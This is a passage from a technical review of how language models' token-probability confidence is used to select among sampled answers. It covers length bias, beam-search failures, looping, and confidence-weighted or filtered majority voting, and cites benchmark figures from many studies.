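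Earlier work by Otth and colleagues (2025), which Kong and colleagues cite, found instead that choosing answers with high confidence in their opening improved mathematical reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest that early confidence is a good sign on easy problems and a bad one on hard ones. This is plausible, but selection can't improve accuracy much where nearly every candidate is already right, so early confidence must also help on some problems of middling difficulty. Users usually can't tell in advance whether it will help on a given problem.

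### What separates success from failure

Selection can change the outcome only on questions with both right and wrong candidates. If these are a share $m$ of all questions, a random choice is right on them at a rate $r$ and the selector at a rate $s$, then

$$\text{gain in accuracy}=m\,(s-r)$$

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports $s$ and $r$ directly for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on each of two tasks. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The other was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each question had 32 candidates, and the table covers only questions with mixed candidates.

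| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Highest log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |

About 70% of the Countdown test questions had both correct and incorrect candidate answers, so choosing by probability raised accuracy over the whole test by about 14 points, but it had no effect on accuracy on GSM8K.

Both tasks used the same starting model, so the difference in results probably comes from the kind of mistake made on each. A Countdown answer is easy to check while writing it, because the expression either equals the target or does not. According to the paper, wrong attempts there are often long, as the model tries one combination after another. In a word problem, the model may misread a sentence and then do every later calculation correctly, so the text may show no sign of uncertainty. Choosing the shortest reasoning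 beat choosing by probability on both tasks, so the probability signal on Countdown may partly have reflected length.

The results on code and mathematics partly fit this explanation. Selection helps when wrong candidates contain visible signs of failure, such as improbable tokens from a high temperature or a search that never succeeds, but not when they follow a mistaken idea fluently, as in the tree problem. Temperature alone does not determine whether selection helps. The GPT-OSS models, sampled at a temperature of 1, gained nothing from selection by plain confidence, while the DeepSeek-R1 distill, sampled at 0.6, gained 7 points. A model that reasons at length may correct its random slips, leaving mainly confident errors.

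Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to whether selecting by confidence will help. For a given model, probability tends to track correctness better on questions the model answers well, but this pattern does not hold across models. On LiveCodeBench, the DeepSeek-R1 distill was the least accurate of the four models and the only one to gain from selecting by plain confidence. On HumanEval, OpenCoder was the most accurate when answers were chosen at random, but it gained nothing from selecting by plain confidence.

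Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, found a similar difference between models in the quality of their reasoning, which another language model graded out of 100. They ranked answers by the mean probability of each answer's least likely tokens. For a DeepSeek-R1 distill with 1.5 billion parameters, the average grade rose from 72.2 for the most confident half of the answers to 79.9 for the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, though that model's most confident answers were still right 79% of the time, the highest share of any model tested. The ranking pooled answers to different questions, so it doesn't show which answer to a single question was best.

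Relying on one candidate is still risky with a better score. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that, with learned confidence scores, returning the top-scoring answer was over 10 points less accurate on average than a weighted vote.

None of these tests covers the strongest current models, whose developers mostly withhold the probabilities. Better models should leave fewer questions with both right and wrong candidates, as on the easy third of LiveCodeBench, where selection had almost nothing left to improve. The mixed questions that remain would be hard for the model, and plain confidence did worst on hard questions.

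## What besides correctness makes an output probable?

An output can be probable because it is short, repetitive or fluent, whether or not its answer is right. Length is the best-documented of these causes. In one recent test, length accounted for all of a popular confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Length

An output's joint probability shrinks with every token, even when each token is highly probable. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while fifty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.08. Averaging per token ranks the longer output higher instead, because 0.95 is higher than 0.9.

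The average has its own bias towards predictable padding. Adding ten tokens of stock phrases, each with probability 0.99, to the ten-token output lowers the joint probability from 0.35 to 0.32 but raises the geometric mean from 0.90 to 0.94, even though the answer is the same. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also argues that length normalization reduces the length bias without fully removing it.

Length can also make a confidence score look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that some automatic measures of correctness, such as ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, also give short answers higher scores. If both the confidence score and the correctness measure are higher for short answers, they will correlate even when neither reflects correctness. Ranking answers by length alone did about as well as real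 confidence scores under such measures, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

### An audit of DeepConf

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* examines DeepConf's lowest-window score. A distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K. The paper computes AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong finished answers, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K.

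| Ranking | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, the audit subtracted each problem's averages and fitted a straight line predicting the score from the logarithm of the length. It then ranked the answers by the part of the score that the line did not explain. This ranking was no better than guessing, and the same was true of mean confidence.

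The lowest-window score depends on length because a longer text has more chances to contain a low window. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect because confidence drifts slowly, so the average over a whole window can still be low. If each token's confidence varied independently, averaging would nearly remove the effect. In MATH500 answers of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on average as the scored portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When the tokens' confidence values were shuffled in the audit to remove the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

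Confidence also fluctuated slightly more from one token to the next in wrong answers, and length did not fully explain this difference. But ranking answers by both fluctuation and length was no better than ranking them by length alone. Stopping low-confidence answers early to save computation did not help either. With half the full computation on MATH500, a vote among fewer complete answers was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule, a difference of about three problems.

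A score that measures length can still help when short answers are more often right, but counting tokens doesn't require the model's probabilities. The audit covers only one small model. On MATH500, the interval for the AUROC with length removed runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest effect is possible.

The relationship between length and correctness may also differ in larger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared each model's shorter and longer answers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On the harder half of the problems, DeepSeek-R1's short answers were right 61% of the time and its long ones 48%. The figures were 22% and 45% for Qwen3-32B, and 48% and 53% for GPT-OSS-120B. For the latter two models, a score that falls with length would tend to favour wrong answers on hard problems.

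### Why better search gave worse translations

Machine translation provided early evidence that the most probable output can be a bad one. Translation systems commonly used beam search, in which a wider beam keeps more partial translations at each step and usually finds a more probable result. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that quality rose and then fell as they widened the beam. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its name.

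Koehn and Knowles traced most of the decline in quality with wider beams to shorter translations. A narrow beam discards a very short translation early because longer partial translations are still more probable. A wide beam can keep it until the longer ones, which lose probability with every word, become less probable. Dividing the log-probability by length improved the best achievable quality for five of eight language pairs, but quality still fell when the beam was very wide.

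In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search could safely drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
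|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. This happened for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Suppose each token of the best non-empty translation has probability 0.7, and the empty translation has probability 0.00001. If the non-empty translation is 20 tokens long, its probability is 0.0008, far higher than the empty one's, but at 40 tokens it falls to 0.0000006, which is lower than the empty one's.

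Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because the search then often returned translations only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length worked much better. On the roughly half of the sentences that Stahlberg and Byrne could test this way, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of 10. They nevertheless regard it as a patch that leaves the model's bias in place.

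### Why even a perfect model can prefer a bad output

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a prompt has $N$ equally likely good responses, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples instead contain one of $m$ bad responses, such as an empty one. Each bad response is more probable than each good one when

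$$\frac{\varepsilon}{m}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}$$

Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, and that translations within each group are equally likely. Each bad translation is more probable than any good one only if bad examples make up more than a third of the data. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts, and with 10 bad ones, a bad share of about $8\times10^{-30}$ is enough. A model trained on such data would almost never produce a bad abstract when sampled, but every bad abstract would be more probable than any good one.

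Random errors have the opposite effect. If writers misspell each word of a 100-word story with a probability of 0.1, a sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one. Selecting by probability can therefore remove scattered errors, as it seemed to do for some of the code sampled at a high temperature, and still favour a bad output that is always worded the same way.

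Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the base model LLaMA-7B's most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions with a single answer, which fits the argument about $N$. Some of its other non-empty responses repeated the prompt. Dividing by length does not reliably prevent this, because a copied prompt can be as long as a good response.

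Exact search is impractical for outputs of thousands of tokens, so it is unclear how often the newest models' most probable output is empty. Empty outputs should rarely affect selection among a few dozen sampled candidates. If a model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will appear in about 0.3% of sets of 32 candidates and 63% of sets of 10,000. When it does appear, ranking by total probability would place it above any long answer, since a 500-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token has a joint probability of about $7\times10^{-12}$. Ranking by average log-probability would avoid this, because the empty output's only token, end-of-text, has a very low probability.

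### Repetition

Text that repeats itself is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average token probability. If a model writes 500 tokens at a probability of 0.7 each and then repeats a passage for 1,500 tokens at 0.99 each, the geometric mean rises from 0.70 to 0.91.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that open reasoning models still get stuck in loops. They counted an output as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, a DeepSeek-R1 distill with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its outputs at low temperature, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. QwQ-32B looped in only 4%, but a small model trained to imitate it looped in 30%. The small model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Raising the temperature mostly stopped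 the looping.

One of their explanations for looping is that a model splits its probability among next steps it can't tell apart. Suppose the training text moves forward 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time, and the model can't distinguish the right step forward from four wrong ones. It gives each of the five a probability of 0.14, so returning to the start, at 0.30, is the most probable step. Small networks trained on a path-finding puzzle of this kind did loop when they always took the most probable step. They reached the goal only 5% of the time, although guessing among the five paths would have succeeded 20% of the time.

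Once a model starts looping, it becomes more confident with each repetition, which makes the loop harder to escape. In the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by adding looping examples to 0.1% of the training data. The average confidence score of such an output would rise while the model made less progress.

### Beam search on current models

Wider beams still do not reliably help. Agarwal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much less accurate once the beam held more than two partial answers, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed level or got worse. With a beam of eight, Qwen3-235B-Instruct solved 10 of 30 problems from AIME 2024. A majority vote among eight ordinary samples solved 25, using a similar number of tokens.

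Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used perplexity to guide beam search in three 7-billion-parameter models. This gave no benefit at any beam width they tested on 5,975 questions from ten domains. They argue that when a score is noisy, a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong path with a very high score. Yano and colleagues explain failures of Best-of-N selection in much the same way. Zenn and Geiping also found beam search unreliable, although their version divided scores by length and used at most three beams.

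These results do not show that today's beam searches return empty text, as the translation systems did. However, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes beam search as prone to repetition. The survey recommends it mainly for tasks such as translation and summarization, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable.

### Fluency or sound reasoning?

A text can also be probable because each sentence reads naturally, even if the argument makes no sense. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the logical links between steps. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini each wrote ten answers to every question in five benchmarks. Kim and Kim then selected answers by average log-probability, entropy or self-certainty, after disrupting the scoring in one of several ways:

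- They scored each step without letting the model see the earlier steps.
- They shuffled the order of the steps.
- They used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to compute the scores.

If the scores measured sound reasoning, these changes should have made selection much worse. Kim and Kim report an average loss in accuracy of less than one percentage point, but the figures in their text, main tables and appendix don't match. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, and the appendix figures are averages over the three scores.

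| Change and model | Text | Main tables | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps hidden, Qwen | +0.8 | −1.8 | not given |
| Earlier steps hidden, Phi | −6.9 | −0.2 | not given |
| Steps shuffled, Llama | 0.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Steps shuffled, Phi | +1.1 | +2.2 | −1.3 |
| Weak scorer, Qwen | 0.7, direction not given | −5.1 | −2.4 |
| Weak scorer, Qwen on GPQA only | −3.9 | −19.2 | −1.2 |

In the main tables, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA falls from 52.0% to 32.8% with the weak scorer. But those tables also put Qwen at 36.4% on GSM8K and 95.6% on the much harder MATH500. The appendix gives about 96% for GSM8K, so the main tables may contain a marking error.

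Averaged over all models and benchmarks, shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in the main tables and 1.2 in the appendix. The weak scorer lowered it by 3.5 and 1.6 points, respectively. These results support a weaker version of the claim, that selection changed fairly little on average, though by more than Kim and Kim state.

Even a small loss does not show that the scores ignore reasoning, because the tables omit the accuracy of a random choice among the ten answers. If selection had gained only two points over a random choice, losing 1.6 points would remove most of the benefit. Kim and Kim say Phi's 23.9% on GPQA is well above random selection, but guessing among the four options would score 25%. They also found that paraphrasing the steps or cutting off the end of the answer made little difference. However, they ran those tests only with Qwen on MATH500, where it was right about 95%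 of the time, so even a bad selector could lose little accuracy.

Kim and Kim propose an alternative score that subtracts the part of confidence due to fluency:

$$R_{\text{causal}}=R-\alpha\hat R$$

Here $R$ is plain self-certainty and $\hat R$ is the self-certainty of each step without the question or the earlier steps. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They report an average gain of 0.39 points over plain self-certainty, but in their table plain self-certainty is better on all five benchmarks, by 0.05 to 1.3 points. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the new score.

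### Phrases that go with a confident answer

The wording of the reasoning can also affect the probability of the final answer. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each model's reasoning and measured the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options summed to 1. Their findings therefore concern the answer token and may not apply to scores averaged over the whole text.

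They used regression to predict this probability from how often phrases of one to five words appeared in the reasoning. For a DeepSeek-R1 distill based on Qwen, "looking options" was associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower. For a distill based on Llama, "wait" was associated with higher confidence, although it often signals doubt. Many phrases were associated with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another. Almost none of the phrases listed for the Qwen distill helped a second regression predict whether the answer was right.

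To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases that most raised its confidence. ECE fell for seven of the nine models. But when they told the models to use those phrases, which should have made overconfidence worse, ECE still fell for five of the models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the prompt in any way, rather than from avoiding the phrases.

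Avoiding the phrases lowered the Llama distill's ECE from 0.245 to 0.079, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. This result is an exception to Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that avoiding the phrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

Their results also help show whether the answer token's probability can still rank answers after written reasoning, which Yaldiz and colleagues left open. With the original prompts, the probability's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 for the six reasoning models, and was 0.53 for GPT-OSS. For most of these models, the probability was nearly useless for deciding which answers to keep.

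## Does confidence add anything to a majority vote?

Confidence usually adds little to a majority vote. Weighting each candidate's vote by its confidence typically raises accuracy by about half a percentage point, if at all. Discarding most of the less confident candidates before voting sometimes helps much more, but it can also lower accuracy by several points.

### Counting answers

A majority vote, also called self-consistency, takes the final answer from each of N candidates and returns the most common one, even if it has less than half of the votes. A weighted vote gives candidate $i$, with final answer $a_i$, a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

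$$V(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

With equal weights this is a majority vote. If one candidate has all the weight, it is Best-of-N selection.

Confidence is worth using only if it improves on a plain majority vote, which takes almost no compute once the candidates exist and doesn't require token probabilities. A vote over many samples returns the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, so confidence could help by ranking a less common correct answer first.

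### Weighting votes by rank

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with voting, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a piece of code will output. The table shows accuracy in percent with 64 candidates per question, or 32 for LiveBench-Math.

| Benchmark | One answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
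|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Picking the candidate with the highest self-certainty beat taking a single answer on every benchmark, but lost to the majority vote on every benchmark. The last column combines the two. Kang and colleagues call this method Borda voting, after an election system based on rankings. They rank the candidates by self-certainty and give the candidate at rank $r$

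$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

votes. Suppose six candidates, from most to least confident, answer C, A, A, B, B, B. A majority vote returns B, and picking the most confident candidate returns C. With $p=1$ the candidates have 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so A wins with 9 against 6 each for B and C. Setting $p=0$ gives the majority vote again, and a large $p$ lets the top candidate decide alone.

On MATH, the rank-weighted vote with $p=1.2$ gained 0.7 points over the plain vote, or about 35 of 5,000 problems. The true gain may be smaller, because Kang and colleagues compared several values of $p$ on the same test questions. With $p=2$, accuracy fell to 60.0%, lower than with the plain vote. Kang and colleagues suggest $p=0.3$ for up to 16 candidates and $p=1.2$ for 32 or more.

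They use ranks because the result of adding up raw scores depends on how the scores are scaled. Raw self-certainty scores can also be so close together that they rarely change the vote. In one of their examples, a right answer has a self-certainty of 17.81 and a wrong one 17.13. Nine votes at 17.81 add up to 160, less than the 171 from ten votes at 17.13, so the wrong answer would still win. Adding raw scores on MATH gave 63.5%, almost the same as the plain vote.

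Choosing the answer with the highest *average* self-certainty did far worse. Its accuracy on MATH was 46.9% with 8 candidates and 32.9% with 64, both below the accuracy of a single answer. When an answer appears only once, its average is just one candidate's score, which is less stable than an average over many candidates. More candidates bring more of these one-off answers, and one of them is likely to have an unusually high score.

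For example, suppose half of the candidates are right, every wrong candidate gives a different answer, and right candidates score 0.5 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With 8 candidates, the right answer has the highest average score about 27% of the time. With 64, it has the highest average less than 1% of the time, although a majority vote would always choose it.

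Some outputs never reached an answer because they repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled. Kang and colleagues also found that, on fairly hard MATH problems, these outputs tended to score as more confident than outputs with answers when measured by perplexity, but less confident when measured by self-certainty. The accuracy comparisons excluded these outputs, so anyone selecting by perplexity would need to exclude them too.

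They also claim that self-certainty, unlike the other scores they tested, does not favour longer outputs. Their evidence is a plot of score against length for one model on LiveBench-Math. The plot pools answers to all the questions, so it does not show whether length affects the ranking of answers to the same question.

The results were similar for a DeepSeek-R1 distill on medium-difficulty MATH problems. With 64 candidates, the best rank-weighted vote scored 88.1% and the plain vote 87.6%. With four candidates, the gain was larger, from 83.6% to 84.8%, perhaps because ties are common in such a small vote and confidence can break them.

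### When answers cannot be counted

A majority vote requires a way to tell when two candidates agree. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so each would get one vote and the result would be a random choice. The same is true of essays and other free-form text.

One alternative is universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Kang and colleagues tested it on programming problems from LiveCodeBench against greedy decoding, which writes one program using the most likely token at each step. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but better with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Picking by self-certainty beat both methods with both models. Confidence therefore has a clearer role where majority voting isn't possible, although other tests of choosing code by its probability had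 mixed results, as described earlier.

### Asking the model about each candidate

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their weighted vote confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). It turns the confidence $c_i$ of each of the $m$ candidates for a question into a weight with a softmax:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one gives almost all the weight to the most confident candidate. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose $T$ separately for each model and score, using a tenth of the questions. The choice of $T$ matters because P(True) tends to be similar for all the candidates. Voting weighted by P(True) matched the accuracy of a plain vote with 46% fewer candidates when the softmax was used, and with 32% fewer when it wasn't.

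Two of the scores compared, length-normalized sequence probability and P(True), need token probabilities. Stated confidence needs only a follow-up question, so it works with any chatbot.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the savings in computation. Weighting the votes of ten candidates by P(True) improved accuracy by a relative 1.1%, for example from 70.0% to 70.8%. Sequence probability improved it by 0.8%, a stated score from 0 to 100 by 0.4%, and a stated yes or no by 0.2%. The 46% saving comes from the same small improvement, because accuracy rises slowly after the first few votes. A plain vote needed 18.6 candidates on average to match a weighted vote of ten.

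Asking also took little extra compute in this setup. The follow-up question added about 20 tokens, the reply was one token, and the model did not have to process its reasoning again.

In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) studied a version of CISC that uses a separate call to a critic model to read each candidate and state a confidence from 0 to 1. They tested five models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 20 candidates per question. Averaged over the 25 combinations, CISC beat the plain vote by 0.6 points. VecCISC groups candidates with similar reasoning and sends only one from each group to the critic. Its better version beat the plain vote by 0.7 points.

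The critic used 77% of all tokens. With the same total number of tokens, a plain majority vote could have used more than four times as many candidates, but Petullo and colleagues did not test that. They report that VecCISC cuts total token use by 47%. However, it cut the critic's tokens by only 32% to 36%, which would reduce the total by 24% to 28%.

A selector can appear to beat a majority vote by a wide margin because it uses answers that the vote lacks. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, tested a selector for questions about images. It favours answers that a model repeats after the image is cropped or altered. The selector scored 31.8 points higher than a majority vote on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, but it had extra short answers to draw on. When they gave the vote equally many short answers about the original image,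 the vote scored 87.6% and the selector 86.2%.

Two other studies used stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state how sure it was and drew 16 answers to each TriviaQA question. The most confident answer was right on 77.8% of the questions, a majority vote on 78.6% and a vote weighted by confidence on 79.1%. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 87.2%, so weighting recovered little of what the majority vote had missed. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting votes by a stated score from 0 to 10 worked better than weighting by three verbal levels, and both beat the plain vote.

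### Filtering out low-confidence candidates

DeepConf (Fu et al.) scores each candidate from its token probabilities, usually by its lowest-window or tail confidence. It then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of candidates and weights their votes by confidence.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each problem. They then drew 512 at random and applied each rule to them, repeating this sampling step 64 times. The table shows accuracy in percent.

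| Model and test | Majority vote | Weighted vote, all candidates | Top tenth by mean confidence | Top tenth by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
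| Mean of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

Weighting votes by confidence, without filtering them, made no difference on average, probably because the raw scores are so similar, as with self-certainty. Filtering has a larger effect because it can change which answer is most common. For example, a right answer with 150 of 512 votes would lose to a wrong one with 200, but would win if it had 30 of the 51 most confident votes.

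Filtering by confidence can also lower accuracy. When Fu and colleagues ranked responses by their least confident window and kept the top tenth, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations and fell in 8, by up to 4.7 points. The average gain was 1.2 points. They attribute the losses to problems on which the model was most confident in a wrong answer. Keeping the top nine tenths was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

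Each of these mathematics contests has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B's improvement to 99.9% on AIME 2025 is therefore about one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the effect of which candidates happen to be drawn, but the result still depends on the same 30 problems.

### How much computation does confidence save?

DeepConf can also stop a candidate before it is finished. It first completes 16 candidates and sets a threshold on lowest-window confidence that would keep the top 10%, or the top 90%, of them. It then abandons any later candidate as soon as the confidence of one of its windows falls below that threshold. It also stops generating new candidates once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

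Fu and colleagues report that the strict threshold, which keeps a tenth of candidates, used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete candidates, and changed accuracy by −4.4 to +7.8 points. The cautious threshold used 17% to 59% fewer tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Much of this saving comes from stopping when the candidates agree. The figures for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 separate the two rules.

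| Rule | Tokens, millions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 512 complete candidates | 200 | 84.8% |
| Cautious threshold | 194 | 86.4% |
| Cautious threshold, stopping at 95% agreement | 88 | 86.4% |
| Strict threshold | 140 | 89.5% |
| Strict threshold, stopping at 95% agreement | 66 | 89.5% |

Abandoning low-confidence candidates saved 3% of the tokens with the cautious threshold and 30% with the strict one. Also stopping once the candidates agreed raised the savings to 56% and 67%. A plain vote could stop at agreement too, but the one in this comparison always used all 512 candidates. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* also found that a vote among fewer complete candidates did at least as well as stopping candidates early. Both points make the case for using confidence to save computation weaker than the headline figures suggest.

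### Independent tests

Other researchers have found smaller gains from DeepConf than the best it achieved on contest problems. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used it to choose actions for a model that operates websites. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tried it on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the top half of the candidates on four mathematics contests and GPQA. The table shows accuracy in percent.

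| Test | Candidates | Majority vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, best variant | 10 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Contests and GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-8B | 128 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Contests and GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 128 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

Li, Zenn and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the plain votes in the table. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote's accuracy on GSM8K to 41.3%, a far larger gain than DeepConf's. They also tried weighting votes by sequence probability in their own method and found equal weights the most robust choice. Zenn and Geiping likewise found that probability weights often did worse than equal ones.

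*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes scoring candidates by how their confidence changes over the course of the text. Its method beat the majority vote by 5.4% on average, DeepConf with mean confidence by 4.8%, and DeepConf with tail confidence and a top-tenth filter by 1.7%. This implies that DeepConf beat the majority vote by about 0.6% with mean confidence and 3.7% with tail confidence and the filter, which again suggests that filtering matters more than weighting.

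*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the most negative result. Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted methods with eight models on five benchmarks, using eight candidates per question. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

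The weighted votes returned the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases and were right in 56.3% of the rest. Two different answers can't both be right, so the plain vote was right in at most 43.7% of those remaining cases. The average gain from weighting was therefore between 0.2 and 0.8 points, in line with the other studies. Althoubi's benchmarks had 83 to 500 questions each, too few to reliably detect a gain of that size in any one combination. Eight candidates also leave little room for the strict filtering that produced DeepConf's largest gains.

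### Choosing the cutoff for each question

Filtering requires a cutoff, and the best one varies widely. With Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues found that it was best to keep 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% or 96% of candidates, depending on the benchmark. They needed the right answers to find these values.

Their own method, distribution-guided voting (DistriVoting), chooses a separate cutoff for each question. It fits two bell curves to the candidates' confidence scores and keeps the candidates that belong to the higher one. The rejected candidates then vote on which answer is most likely wrong, with the least confident counting most. If that answer differs from the leading answer among the kept candidates, the method removes it from the vote. Finally, it divides the remaining candidates into confidence bands, holds a weighted vote in each, and then holds another among the winners.

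With 128 candidates, this raised average accuracy from the plain vote's 73.1% to 77.0% for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and from 73.9% to 76.0% for Qwen3-32B. Most of the gain came from using the bell curves to select candidates, since a simple weighted vote among the selected candidates scored 76.6% and 75.8%. The largest improvement, from 69.1% to 82.6% on HMMT, amounts to about four problems. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, each model gained a little over two points.

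The method needs many candidates to fit the curves well, and with eight it was no better than keeping the top half. It also assumes that the more confident group is more often right. On hard problems where wrong answers have the highest confidence, such as those Kong and colleagues found, it would keep the wrong group.

### When wrong answers agree

Majority voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, and reasoning models' wrong answers match more often. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Nine of those combinations had enough problems that both modes often got wrong to compare the modes on those problems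 alone, and the rate was still higher in all nine.

Reasoning also left fewer problems where this mattered, because the share on which fewer than half of the candidates were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten combinations. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single answer, with or without reasoning.

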